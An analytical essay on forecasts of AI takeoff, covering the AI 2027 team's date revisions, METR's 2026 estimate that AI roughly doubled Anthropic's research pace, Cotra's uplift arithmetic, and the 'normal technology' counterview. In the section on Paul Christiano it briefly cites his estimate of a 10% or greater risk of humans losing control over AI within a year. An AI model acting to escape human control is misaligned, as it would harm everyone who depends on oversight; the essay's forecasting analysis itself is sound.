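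Titotal's critique shows that the data were not enough to single out 2027, but it gives much less reason to think 2027 was too early. Titotal drew six curves, each based on a different story, which put superhuman coders anywhere from less than a year away to never, with most of them within ten years. The date came from the forecasters' judgement, and Lifland accepted that the number of freely chosen parameters was a reason to distrust it.

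The 2025 essay *you can ignore that ai 2027 forecast* argues that the AI 2027 team gave no adequate reason to expect AI to match the best researchers at judging results, noticing gaps or weighing one line of research against another. That remains a serious question about the second half of the scenario. The essay also describes the companies' turn towards selling products as a sign that they were "quietly flailing", a judgement that now looks wrong.

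### Later, then earlier

The table covers the two forecasters with the longest published record. Its milestones differ slightly. An automated coder, meaning an AI that a company would rather keep than its human programmers, is a somewhat lower bar than a superhuman coder.

| Forecast made | Milestone | Kokotajlo's median | Lifland's median |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | Intelligence explosion (Kokotajlo), superhuman coder (Lifland) | 2028 | 2030 |
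| Start of 2026 | Automated coder | late 2029 | early 2032 |
| April 2026 | Automated coder | mid-2028 | mid-2030 |
| August 2026 | Automated coder | November 2027 | January 2030 |
| November 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher | likely in 2027 | likely in 2027 |

The later dates at the start of 2026 came with a rebuilt model, the AI Futures Model. *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025) put full coding automation three to five years later than the old model, largely because the team now expected less help from AI before that point. This reason was close to titotal's criticism of the speed-ups.

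In February 2026 the team compared the scenario with events. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* that quantitative measures had moved at about 65% of the predicted pace, and later raised the figure to about 75%. The best score on a standard programming benchmark had reached 74.5% by mid-2025, against a predicted 85%. OpenAI's revenue was slightly ahead of the prediction, at $20 billion a year rather than $18 billion. The measure most relevant to a takeoff, how much AI speeds up research, was well behind, mainly because Lifland and Kokotajlo had lowered their estimate of its level in early 2025.

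The forecasters' assessment of progress on the time horizon depended heavily on the baseline. Progress ran at 1.04 times the pace of a typical simulation from their 2025 model, but at only 0.66 times the pace shown in the faulty graph they had published.

AI 2027 puts full coding automation at about the start of 2027, some 21 months after publication. The grade can be used to adjust that date. At 65% of the scenario's pace, automation would take 32 months and arrive at the end of 2027, while at 75% it would take 28 months and arrive in August 2027. Lifland and Kokotajlo expected growth in computing power and staff to slow, so in February they moved the start of the takeoff to mid-2028.

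Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead (2026) then moved the dates earlier again in *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, citing METR's revised task suite, new models that stayed on the faster trend, and the rapidly growing use of coding agents. Kokotajlo also cut his estimate of the 80% time horizon an automated coder would need from three years to one, because Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him. If time horizons double every four months, that change alone moves his date about six months earlier, a third of the total shift in his forecast.

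In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, published in August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) added two ways of estimating the date. One extrapolates AI companies' revenue. The other, which they prefer, extrapolates coding uplift, the factor by which AI multiplies programmers' labour. Kokotajlo put the current uplift at 2 and thought an automated coder would correspond to about 20. In the model, the gain above 1 grows exponentially, so it must rise from 1 to 19, which takes 4.2 doublings. At his estimate of five months per doubling, that takes 21 months and gives a date of May 2028. If the current uplift were 1.04, the lowest figure he considered plausible, the date would slip by only two years, to 2030.

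Kokotajlo gained some confidence from the full model giving him similar dates whether he used uplift, revenue or time horizons. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* acknowledges in a footnote that the three forecasters may have unconsciously biased their inputs towards their existing views. Their ranges also remained very wide, with Lifland's central 80% running from June 2027 to October 2070.

### The November 2026 update

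Less than three months later, the team published a much more confident forecast, *Q3.5 Timelines Update*. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) all think a superhuman AI researcher will probably arrive in 2027. They define this as the point at which a company would rather have only AI researchers than the world's best human team without AI. They also give a 35% to 65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work will exist before 2028.

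Their main reason was an investigation by METR, which estimated in November that Anthropic's models were improving about 1.9 times as fast as before. METR guessed that AI caused roughly 80% of the extra speed. Since 80% of 0.9 is about 0.7, AI alone would have made progress about 1.7 times as fast. If AI had caused only half of the extra speed, the figure would be 1.45.

In August, even Kokotajlo's version of the AI Futures Model, the most aggressive of the three, had implied a less than 4% chance that AI would speed up progress this much by November. The team also calculated that reality was now five months ahead of the scenario. 凤凰网's *前OpenAI研究员改口* (2026), a Chinese news report, explains that the team simulated the story's approximate course and found that overall progress reached 1.7 times its normal speed in about April 2027. The story's own figures suggest a smaller lead. With half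 of progress coming from algorithms, the threefold speed-up in algorithmic progress in January 2027 already makes overall progress twice as fast. The simulation gives a later date partly because a better algorithm improves a model only after a training run.

The update combines several methods of dating a superhuman AI researcher.

| Method | Result |
|---|---|
| Keep only the simulations in which AI's speed-up reaches 1.7 by November 2026 | February 2027 |
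| Extend the recent improvement in AI's research taste | July or September 2027 |
| Extend the growth in research speed-up per point of AI capability | July or December 2027 |
| Extend the share of Anthropic's research that AI automates | late 2027 |
| Extend staff estimates of their own productivity | mid-2028 |

The earliest date is also the most fragile. The AI Futures Model runs many simulations with different assumptions, and this method discards those that contradict METR's estimate. With Kokotajlo's assumptions, fewer than 4 runs in 100 remain. This could mean that the assumptions behind those few runs are right, that the model is wrong, or that the 1.7 estimate is too high. Discarding the other runs assumes the first explanation. In November, Lifland and colleagues themselves looked for faults in the model and reached no firm conclusion. They also found that the date moves later if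 the remaining runs must also match a speed-up of 1.2 in May 2026.

Extrapolating the improvement in research taste is more robust, because it needs only the recent rate of progress and not METR's guess about the cause. But most of the methods depend on what one company's models and staff were doing in 2026, so their rough agreement is weaker support than agreement among five independent estimates would be.

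Tadepalli (2026), in *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027*, largely endorses METR's findings but objects to how the team used them. He points out that METR studied AI research, whereas people who expect a slow takeoff usually doubt the next step, from automated AI research to expertise in every other field. That step may require data that are slow to collect. His objection has little effect on the forecast of a superhuman AI researcher, though he also suspects that extra computing power for experiments caused part of the acceleration. Mowshowitz puts the chance of such a researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50%. He also thinks many people reacted to METR's report because they had ignored earlier evidence from the companies.

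### Updating or fitting

Forecasters should revise their dates as evidence arrives, and nobody should be able to predict the direction of the revisions. The AI 2027 team's record meets this standard better than its critics might expect. The team moved its dates later when it found that its old model had overestimated how much AI would help with research, and earlier when coding agents improved faster than expected. Its willingness to push the forecast back by two years suggests that it was not just defending a prediction. The team also graded its own scenario and published the errors it found.

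Some evidence also supports the suspicion that the model is too loose to test. Its structure, milestones and most important inputs all changed within 18 months. Until August, the forecasters hadn't agreed on whether their dates allowed for a government slowdown. When events fell in a range that the most aggressive version had given less than a 4% chance, the team kept the model and changed the forecast.

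Both readings can be true, because forecasters can update honestly while using a loose model. It makes sense to treat the dates as the opinions of well-informed people who revise them in public, and to give the simulations little weight. The November forecast is also easier to test than earlier ones. Lifland's August range was consistent with almost any outcome before 2070, but "probably in 2027" could turn out to be wrong within 13 months.

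The forecast could be right even if companies still employ human researchers at the end of 2027, because its definition compares AI working alone with people working alone, and staff could remain useful after AI passed that point. A fair test would give AI agents and an expert team without AI the same computing power and let each choose its own questions, run the experiments and draw the conclusions. If the experts still did clearly better in December 2027, the forecast would have failed. Repeating METR's measurement in mid-2027 could give an earlier warning. If AI's contribution to the pace were still near 1.7, the acceleration that the fastest simulations depend on would be missing.

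How much a failed forecast should count against the team depends on what probability it meant by "likely". Suppose the team meant 70% and a sceptic says 10%. If no superhuman AI researcher appears, the evidence favours the sceptic by three to one, since the sceptic gave that outcome 90% and the team gave it 30%. If one does appear, the evidence favours the team by seven to one.

The forecast also assumes no substantial deliberate slowdown, and the same update calls for a pause. If governments or companies agreed to one, the forecast would no longer apply, but that wouldn't make it wrong. The condition is reasonable, but the team would have to say beforehand how large a slowdown counts as substantial. Otherwise, if a company held back one model for two months and no superhuman researcher had appeared by December 2027, the two sides could disagree about whether the forecast had been tested.

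## METR's 2026 measurement of acceleration at Anthropic

The AI 2027 team moved its forecast to 2027 mainly because of a measurement in METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), for which METR's staff studied AI's effect on AI research from inside the company. Until November 2026, outsiders had to infer that effect from public benchmarks, surveys and company statements.

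### Eleven weeks of internal data

Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) describes an eleven-week study, from 12 August to 29 October, that took the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff. METR interviewed about 15 Anthropic employees and studied internal data on benchmark scores, training compute, headcount and AI use. Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026) adds that METR saw employee surveys and test results for unreleased models, but did not have unrestricted access to those models or to Anthropic's systems. METR is funded by donations and takes no payment from AI companies, though they give it free access to their models.

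METR's main yardstick was the AECI, Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. No single benchmark can track progress for long, because early models score near zero on a hard test and later ones score near 100%. Epoch AI therefore fits one equation to many models and many benchmarks at once:

expected score = σ(a × (C − D))

C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and a is how sharply scores on that benchmark rise with capability. The function σ is the same logistic curve that METR uses for time horizons, so a model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty should score 50%. Overlapping tests link the models, which puts a model from 2024 and one from 2026 on the same scale even if no single test suits both.

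In *dprkay's Shortform*, forum user dprkay (2026) redrew METR's graph and put the recent trend at 29 points a year. METR found that this was 1.9 times the earlier rate, so Anthropic's models used to gain about 15 points a year. In Epoch's version, each doubling of training compute adds about 4.5 points. If the AECI has the same scale, a year of progress once equalled a tenfold increase in training compute and now equals almost a 90-fold increase.

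### How much faster

METR compared progress since October 2025 with progress between March 2024 and October 2025.

| Estimate | Recent pace relative to the earlier one |
|---|---|
| Anthropic's models on the AECI | 1.9 (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| The same under other analysis choices | 1.1 to 2.9 |
| With all developers' models included | 1.4 |
| METR's overall judgement | about 2, with 1.3 or 3 no surprise |

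METR offers two explanations for the lower figure of 1.4. Anthropic's earlier figures may have been too low, which would make 1.9 an overestimate of the acceleration. Alternatively, other developers may tune their models to benchmarks more than Anthropic does, in which case 1.4 may be an underestimate. METR also notes that the earlier period may have been unusually slow, which would make an ordinary year look fast.

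Each year has only a few models, so one exceptional model can change the slope of the trend line. The obvious candidate is Claude Mythos, which belongs to a larger family than Anthropic's Opus models. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) concedes that the public models alone could show a single jump at Mythos with no change in the rate before or after. He argues that the unreleased models rule this out, since including the newest of them raised the estimate from about 1.7 to 1.9. dprkay agrees that a jump alone doesn't fit, but finds that a jump followed by a slope 1.63 times as steep fits quite well. A jump adds to only one year's total, while a steeper slope adds to every year's, so on dprkay's reading a forecast for 2027 should start from roughly 25 points a year instead of 29.

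Anthropic had already come close to the same number. Its public risk report in August said that AI had sped up its research considerably, though by less than a factor of two. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, reports that the private version of the report put the central estimate just below two, and that METR calculated 1.97 from one of its indicators. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with Anthropic that catastrophic risk from the company's July models was low, but finds it plausible that those models had already passed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

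The cause of the acceleration is harder to establish than its pace, because nobody can rerun the year at Anthropic without AI. METR guesses, with substantial uncertainty, that AI caused a majority of the current acceleration, perhaps 80%. It is confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause, and thinks that factors other than AI probably played a part in late 2025. METR mostly measured people working faster with AI, which is a long way from AI doing the research alone. It found that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions on its own to the most important parts of model training, though researchers described "signs of life".

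### Cotra's calculation

If AI has doubled the pace of progress, it must have sped up the researchers by much more. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but took no part in the assessment, estimates how much more. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, begins by treating AI capability as training compute multiplied by the efficiency of the software. Their growth rates then add up, so if compute grows no faster than before, software has to supply all of the extra progress:

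software speed-up = 1 + (overall speed-up − 1) ÷ software's share of earlier progress

For the overall rate of progress to double, software must improve three times as fast if it previously supplied half of all progress, or 2.5 times as fast if it supplied two thirds. Cotra considers 2.5 to 3 reasonable but uses a range of 2 to 3, because both the size of the speed-up and AI's contribution to it are uncertain.

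She then assumes that research depends equally on labour and on compute for experiments, in a form that economists call Cobb-Douglas:

research output = √(labour × experiment compute)

With the same compute, doubling output takes four times the labour and tripling it takes nine times, which gives her range of 4 to 9. The table repeats both steps for METR's different estimates, assuming that AI caused 80% of the acceleration and that software previously supplied half of all progress.

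| Measured pace | Pace with AI's contribution only | Software speed-up | Labour uplift needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.1 | 1.08 | 1.2 | 1.3 |
| 1.4 | 1.32 | 1.6 | 2.7 |
| 1.9 | 1.72 | 2.4 | 6 |
| 2.9 | 2.52 | 4.0 | 16 |

Small changes in the measured pace therefore produce large changes in the required uplift, which is about as sensitive to the weight on labour. At the measured pace of 1.9, the required uplift falls from 6 to 3.8 if labour counts for two thirds of research output, and rises to more than 14 if it counts for one third. Cobb-Douglas also assumes that extra labour can always replace some experiments. With an elasticity of substitution of 0.5, the low case in the economic models, unlimited labour could at most double research output, so no uplift could make software improve 2.4 times as fast.

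If that pessimistic case is true, something other than labour must have improved. AI might choose better experiments, or Anthropic might have had more compute for them. Experiment compute could have grown faster than before even if training compute did not, and Tadepalli suspects that this explains part of the acceleration. If Anthropic had twice as much experiment compute as its earlier trend implied, the necessary uplift would fall from 6 to 3.

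In her last step, Cotra allows for ideas becoming harder to find. A company that moves faster uses up the easy ideas sooner, so it needs more labour to keep up its new pace, but its human workforce grows no faster than before. She raises her estimate to "maybe" 10 for this reason and gives no derivation. One can be built from the finding of Cunningham and colleagues that research staff and experiment compute both roughly tripled each year under the old pace. After six months at double speed, software is half a year ahead of schedule, and keeping even the old pace from there would take 1.7 times the effort.

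| Software speed-up | Uplift needed at the start | After 3 months | After 6 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 times | 4 | 7 | 12 |
| 2.5 times | 6 | 14 | 32 |
| 3 times | 9 | 27 | 81 |

Cotra's figure of 10 is near the bottom of this table. It fits if software has improved about twice as fast for less than half a year, but not if software has improved three times as fast for even three months. Anyone who finds an uplift of 30 or 80 absurd has a reason to doubt the doubled pace, AI's share of it, or one of the assumptions connecting these to the uplift.

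### What the staff report

Cotra finds it reassuring that Anthropic's staff informally report an uplift of about 12, by which she means that they work as if each day lasted 12 days. That is more than a team of 12 could do, since teams waste time on coordination. But her calculation would have been consistent with almost any report between 3 and 30, so the match is little evidence that it is right.

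The staff reports are also weak evidence on their own. When METR reviewed an earlier Anthropic risk report in May, it concluded that the report's staff survey provided little information about risk. METR (2026) objected to the survey's small sample and to the coarseness and framing of its questions, and added that, in its experience, people judge their own productivity badly. The developers in METR's 2025 trial had misjudged theirs.

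Even a truthful answer may measure the wrong quantity. In its own survey of AI use, METR (2026) asked separately how much less time a task takes (speed) and how much more useful work gets done (value). Speed gains can exceed value gains when people use AI for tasks they would otherwise have skipped. A July note by METR (2026) gives the example of low-stakes code, which AI may write more than 20 times as fast as a person. If that code is worth only 5% to 20% as much as normal code, the gain in value is between nothing and fourfold. AI code may also be more than twice as long as human code that does the same job, and some researchers may produce code because they enjoy it.

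The same note includes a guess that Anthropic's overall research would go twice as fast at a researcher uplift of about 3.5. That is close to the uplift of 4 that Cotra's square gives for a doubling of research output. The 3.5 figure falls below her range only if the doubling refers to all AI progress, including gains from bigger training runs.

Better surveys could narrow the gap. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, written about an earlier staff estimate, proposes surveying employees who understand the different meanings of uplift and have thought about forecasting, even if they are not a representative sample. It calls the level of uplift an unusually tractable disagreement, because a high figure would lead the author to forecast substantially earlier dates and a low one should lead some Anthropic staff to forecast later ones.

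### Evidence the public can't see

The public can't check most of METR's reasoning. Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information, and it removed a majority of the evidence METR found most informative. According to Bot Mutiny, the missing material includes estimates of algorithmic progress, important intermediate measures, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. Anthropic said it was withholding information that could speed up its competitors. METR kept the right to tell readers when its findings depended on hidden evidence.

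Mowshowitz thinks the published graph is only the part of the case that METR was allowed to make, and that the full case is stronger. He may be right, but METR writes that much of the unpublished evidence had several plausible interpretations and that Anthropic's own researchers were unsure how to read it. If the evidence were published, people might therefore still disagree about how to interpret it.

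Anthropic's interests are another reason for caution. Chan and Huamani (2026), in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, note that the company was preparing to sell shares to the public, possibly in the largest such sale ever. invertedpassion (2026), in *Making sense of Recursive Self Improvement*, warns that a company in that position gains by appearing to accelerate. But acceleration attracts regulators as well as investors, and the August risk report does not fit this suspicion well, because Anthropic's public statement in it made the speed-up sound smaller than its private estimate did.

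METR disclosed that one member of its team had discussed a job with Anthropic, received an offer and declined it. A colleague without that conflict reviewed the member's work. METR also acknowledged that criticising redactions could lead companies to deny it access in future. Midway through the project, Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divides its compute between safety and capabilities.

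METR's measurement is narrower than some headlines suggested. Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026) opens by stating that Anthropic is developing AI systems about twice as quickly as a year ago, but METR's estimate concerns well-specified tasks, and METR is unsure how far it extends to messier work. Naam found the same weakness in benchmark trends when he compared them with OpenAI's internal results. As more models approach full marks, fewer benchmarks can distinguish them, and Kinniment and colleagues warned two weeks later that the capabilities relevant to AI research were getting harder to measure.

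The assessment also covers only one company. Anthropic may use AI in its research more than its competitors do, or may have had an unusually good year. The estimate of 1.4 for all developers doesn't show whether Anthropic is typical, because it combines leading companies with others and doesn't measure how much each of them relies on AI.

### Why a doubling may not compound

Cotra writes in the subtitle of her essay that if acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation implies superintelligence within a year. METR's data can't show whether acceleration will compound, because they include only one rate from before October 2025 and one from after. Those rates are consistent with a permanent step to a higher speed, a temporary burst, or the start of a continuing increase.

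Cotra's last step shows that, on the assumptions of the second table, a company whose software improves at twice the old rate must multiply its labour uplift by nine every year just to maintain that pace. An uplift of 12 today would have to reach 108 in a year, and further acceleration would require more. This is possible, since more efficient software and additional chips both enlarge the AI workforce. But the requirement is another form of the condition for self-sustaining acceleration, that each improvement must supply more research effort than it uses up, and measuring the current speed doesn't test whether that condition holds.

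METR looked for obstacles to further acceleration and, Lorica reports, found none that would obviously prevent it over the next year. Mowshowitz adds that METR saw no strong diminishing returns either. The details are redacted, so outsiders can't tell whether METR found positive evidence that acceleration could continue or only failed to find a limit.

The second would be weak evidence, because a bottleneck is hard to notice before it limits progress. Suppose a fifth of the research process can't be sped up. The whole process can then never run more than five times as fast. It reaches double speed when the other four fifths run 2.7 times as fast, and the fixed part then takes up only 40% of the remaining time. To run four times as fast overall, it would need the other four fifths to run 16 times as fast. A company in this position would honestly report rapid acceleration and no obvious bottleneck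 shortly before its progress slowed.

### Who moved and who didn't

Mowshowitz reports that METR's staff were among those surprised, and that Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 this year. Mowshowitz changed his own forecast little. He thinks people should have believed the companies months earlier. In a later post, he worries that some people now expect superintelligence in 2027, which he considers only a serious possibility.

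Paul Christiano, who heads the Alignment Research Center and previously led alignment work at OpenAI, gave the starkest of the new forecasts. He had recently joined OpenAI's board but spoke as a private citizen. *On Dwarkesh Patel's November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that he puts the chance of superintelligence within a year at "maybe" one third if nobody slows down. He puts the risk of losing control over the next year closer to 10% than to 1%, and significantly above 10% if developers go ahead at full speed. He argues that automated research would rapidly increase the amount and quality of labour going into AI. These are one expert's judgements, and Patel (2026), in *Paul Christiano*, presents them with a concrete scenario rather than a model that others could rerun.

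Dwarkesh Patel's forecast moved almost as far. Earlier in 2026 he would have put superintelligence at least most of a decade away, but he now expects it by 2030 and thinks 2027 is plausible. He cites METR's doubling and figures from OpenAI, where the top 10% of researchers by AI use went from using about $1,000 of coding agents a day at the start of the summer to more than $7,000 by the end of August. The OpenAI figures don't measure how much the researchers discovered with those agents.

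Ege Erdil, whose 2024 survey of returns to research had found the evidence inconclusive, remained sceptical. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, hosted by Patel (2026), he gave about a 20% chance that an intelligence explosion produces AI more competent than any human expert before 2029, while Kokotajlo put it above 50%. Erdil's median date for full automation is 2040, but he expects that by next year AI will beat any video game on the Steam store and fold laundry through a robot at roughly human speed. Both men thought their estimates were too close to change how seriously the world should prepare.

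If the pace of progress has doubled, AI companies' revenue should perhaps be growing faster too, and Patel asked Christiano why its growth was slowing. In May, revenue growth had appeared to be accelerating. Todd calculated that the combined revenue of leading AI companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at an annual rate of eightfold in early 2026. He also observed that competition from free models can hold prices below the value of the product. Slower revenue growth is therefore some evidence against a broad acceleration, but it could also result from lower prices.

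A reader who uses AI daily at work told Patel that he saw nothing like the progress Patel described. Patel largely agrees about the present. He replies that AI is still worse than people at almost everything, and that a model that solves famous mathematical problems can't edit his videos. His forecast requires AI to excel only at AI research. He argues that this would compress the progress from GPT-3 to GPT-6 into a single year and produce more general systems. This reply addresses the objection, but the whole forecast then depends on AI doing AI research well.

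Cindy Wu disputes that point, arguing that improving a score is easy once someone has defined a good one. She says most of the work in building general AI is turning vague goals into measures that a model can't game, and creating the data to train on. Patel answers that good measures already exist. Developers can test how well a model predicts text it has never seen, how quickly it masters an unfamiliar video game, or whether a model trained only on texts from before 1700 could work out general relativity. He adds that methods developed for one task often work for many. For example, the transformer's inventors built it for translation, and it is now the network design behind today's language models.

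Patel cites a study he funded, in which the Princeton student Jerry Han compared public training datasets and network designs from 2019 to 2026. Better data explained more of the progress than better designs did. Most of the data improvement came from filtering data and generating it artificially. AI researchers can do this without expertise in other fields, so Patel expects AI to take over that work as well.

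The study covers pre-training, the first stage, when a model learns from large amounts of text. Wu's objection applies more strongly to reinforcement learning, a later stage. invertedpassion describes an industry worth about $10 billion that hires specialists in fields such as private equity to build realistic practice tasks and write the criteria for success. AI agents already help with this, but the specialists still judge what good work looks like. Patel's answer would be much stronger if AI companies could stop paying for that judgement and their models kept improving at such tasks.

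## The rival forecast that AI is a normal technology

METR measured work inside an AI company, while the best-known rival to the takeoff forecasts is mostly about what happens after that work leaves the company. In April 2025 Narayanan and his Princeton colleague Sayash Kapoor published *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute. They expect AI to change the world as electricity and the internet did, over decades and under human control. A "normal" technology in this sense can still be a major one, and in *What will be left for us to work on?* (Narayanan, 2026), a talk to machine-learning researchers, Narayanan puts AI on the scale of the industrial revolution.

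Narayanan and Kapoor use the phrase "normal technology" to describe current AI, predict its future and recommend how to treat it. Someone could agree that today's AI is a tool and still doubt that it will remain one. So the prediction needs its own premises, just as the forecast in *AI 2027* does.

### What the slow forecast assumes

Narayanan and Kapoor argue that inventing AI methods, building products with them and adopting those products are separate stages, each with its own speed limit. A better model directly speeds up only the first stage. Narayanan's slides, also titled *AI as Normal Technology*, illustrate the stages with programming. Language models were the invention, and AI code editors were the product. Adoption began when individuals used the editors to make simple apps, and it will go further if software becomes highly personalised.

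They also assume that adoption takes decades, because people have to change how they work and organise companies. Electric power was available from the 1880s, but American factories saw their largest productivity gains from it in the 1920s, after owners had rebuilt them around electric motors. The economist John Quiggin noticed a similar gap when he reviewed Kurzweil's book in 2005, and he reprinted the review in *The Singularity has been postponed* (Quiggin, 2026). Computing was advancing at unprecedented speed, yet Americans spent more time in their cars than a generation earlier. Quiggin's copy of the book took six weeks to arrive from the United States, about as long as his great-grandfather would have waited for a book to come by steamship.

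Narayanan and Kapoor also consider superintelligence a poor guide to how powerful an AI system is. They call the usual concept incoherent and prefer to ask how much a system can change its surroundings, which depends partly on what people let it do. They expect AI to have little room to outperform trained people at some important tasks, such as predicting elections or persuading people to act against their own interests. Finally, they assume that people can keep control of AI even when it is far more advanced than today's, and they describe a world in which a growing share of people's work is controlling it.

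They present all this as the median outcome and give no probabilities. A median leaves half the probability on the faster side, so the forecast allows for a substantial chance that AI transforms the economy much sooner. It would contradict *AI 2027* more clearly if it gave a figure for that chance.

### Anthropic's chart of AI-led research

In September 2026 Anthropic published figures that seemed to favour the faster forecasts. *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* includes a chart of how much AI contributes to the company's AI research and development. The chart uses an Epoch AI scale similar to the levels for self-driving cars. At level 0, AI plays no part. The middle levels cover assistance and collaboration. At level 4, AI does most of a task from a high-level instruction while people supervise, and at level 5 it works without them.

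IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), a Chinese news report, describes the method. Anthropic drew about 15,000 model-development tasks from its July work logs, Slack messages and other documents. It sorted them into 542 categories, 378 of them at the finest level of detail. Claude then investigated how staff did each kind of work and how much AI contributed, and a separate Claude model assigned the level. AI led 26% of the work in August, up from less than 1% in February. More than 90% of the work involved at least collaboration with AI, but none of it reached level 5.

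The company's own AI produced the ratings, and it might overrate its part in the work. The sample also leaves out anything staff didn't write down. A team leader's unrecorded decision to abandon a project, for example, may matter more than a hundred logged tasks.

Narayanan welcomed the chart but argued that it didn't show that an intelligence explosion was close. He listed six things that people confuse. The table applies his list to AI research.

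| Development | What it would mean in an AI laboratory | Evidence by November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Task delegation | AI does a task under human supervision | 26% of Anthropic's research work in August |
| Task automation | AI does the task with nobody involved | None of the work Anthropic measured |
| Process automation | AI also does everything that connects the tasks | None |
| Faster progress | Models improve more quickly | About twice the earlier pace at Anthropic, by METR's estimate |
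| Recursive self-improvement | AI builds its successor in a closed loop | None, and OpenAI says it isn't happening |
| Intelligence explosion | The closed loop keeps accelerating | None |

Narayanan uses "recursive self-improvement" to mean a fully closed loop, a much stricter definition than Ord's. He expects people to remain a bottleneck even if AI can do every task. People can hand a task to AI once they understand it well enough to specify it, but he expects them to keep doing the essential, hard-to-define work between tasks, such as noticing that two teams' results don't fit together.

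How much that bottleneck matters depends on how long supervision takes, which Anthropic's chart doesn't measure. The table shows the labour uplift, assuming that the percentages are shares of working time and that AI helps only with the tasks it leads.

| Time to supervise a task, compared with doing it | Uplift when AI leads 26% | Uplift when AI leads 100% |
|---|---|---|
| One half | 1.1 | 2 |
| One quarter | 1.2 | 4 |
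| One tenth | 1.3 | 10 |

On these assumptions, the first 26% makes little difference, however much time supervision takes. Once AI leads everything, supervision time determines whether researchers work twice as fast or ten times as fast. Narayanan is therefore right that the chart alone can't establish an explosion, but if it reached 100%, the speedup could be either modest or very large.

He separates productivity from progress because individual scientists have become more productive while science as a whole has slowed by most measures. AI could make this worse, because researchers who consult similar models may end up with similar ideas. He thought it was probably too early to tell whether this would affect AI companies. About six weeks later, METR estimated that Anthropic's progress had doubled and that AI was the main cause. METR's estimate weakens the suggestion that AI-assisted research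 might produce more activity without more progress, at least as benchmarks measure it. It also shows that the six developments need not happen in order, because progress sped up while the level 5 share was still zero.

### When AI began writing the code

Narayanan's main evidence about the effects of a rising level 4 share comes from software engineering. A year earlier, many people had expected software output to explode and engineers to become obsolete once AI wrote nearly all code. AI now writes most of the code at some companies. At Anthropic, AI's share of the code rose from the low single digits before February 2025 to more than 80% in May 2026, according to the company's *When AI builds itself*.

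AI agents have increased the amount of code far more than the amount of finished software. *Why AI hasn't replaced software engineers, and won't* (Narayanan and Kapoor, 2026) cites a study of 100,000 developers on the code-sharing site GitHub. AI agents led to eight times as many lines of code but only 30% more releases, so the average release took about six times as much code. Anthropic reports that its typical engineer merges eight times as much code per day as in 2024, but says this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity.

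Narayanan and Kapoor explain the gap by dividing software work into deciding what to build, executing the plan and delivering something the team can answer for. AI has shortened the second step. They cite earlier studies whose estimates of the time developers spent coding range from 9% to 61%. If AI makes coding eight times as fast and nothing else changes, a 30% rise in output implies that coding used to take about 26% of the time, which is well within that range and so consistent with their explanation.

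Fewer engineers have lost their jobs than one would think from the headlines. Economists at the US Federal Reserve found that employment of engineers is still growing, but about three percentage points a year more slowly than it would have without AI. If that gap lasted three years, there would be roughly 9% fewer jobs than otherwise. Most of the effect comes from slower hiring. Companies have blamed AI for large layoffs, but Narayanan and Kapoor found other causes in every case they examined. For example, the payments company Block had more than tripled its staff during the pandemic and was under financial pressure, and an activist investor had demanded cuts at Snap.

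New York State has asked companies since March 2025 to say whether AI contributed to a mass layoff. By late May 2026, only Nespresso had said yes, for 46 of about 25,000 workers. Companies may be reluctant to report AI's role, so the true number could be higher. But in a survey of more than 1,000 executives, only 2% had made large job cuts because of AI they had already put to use, while 21% had made them in anticipation of AI.

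The evidence on quality is mixed. In a set of recorded sessions with coding agents, developers kept only 44% of the code the agents produced. Code that users had accepted without supervising the agent introduced security flaws at nine times the human rate. The developers had volunteered their data, so they may not be typical. Many of Anthropic's staff thought Claude's code was worse than human code in late 2025 but about equal by June 2026. Narayanan says it remains unclear whether software has become better for its users, and he cites burnout among engineers as another drawback.

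The precedent is good evidence against expecting a sudden change when AI's share of a task approaches 100%. It also fits Anthropic's experience. In August, the company reported a less than twofold speed-up when Claude already wrote a "large majority" of the code going into its products, according to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs* (2026). But the precedent is weaker evidence about how much AI will gradually speed up AI research. Software teams need to find out what customers want and maintain what they sell. A laboratory testing a training method has less deciding and delivering to do, because it can often tell from a score whether the method works.

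### Trials of open-ended research

Whether AI can make the decisions in research is partly an empirical question, and Narayanan, Kapoor and their colleagues have tested it. Most earlier tests used narrow tasks with answers a computer could check, or sent AI-written papers to overstretched and inconsistent peer reviewers. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026) introduces "shadow evaluations", in which an AI agent receives the central question of a good unpublished paper, so it can't have learned the answer in training. The researchers who wrote the unpublished paper then grade the agent's work, because they are among the people best placed to notice a missed idea or an unjustified conclusion.

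The team ran two such trials in 2026 and summarised them in *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*. Narayanan lists creativity and judgement among the agents' limitations. Owen (2026) of Epoch AI reached the same conclusion in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, using early results from a different test. The team's trials used only two papers, a very small sample, and the graders knew their own approach, which might lead them to undervalue a different one. Narayanan also thinks AI could overcome its current limitations soon, so he doesn't base his argument about Anthropic's chart on them.

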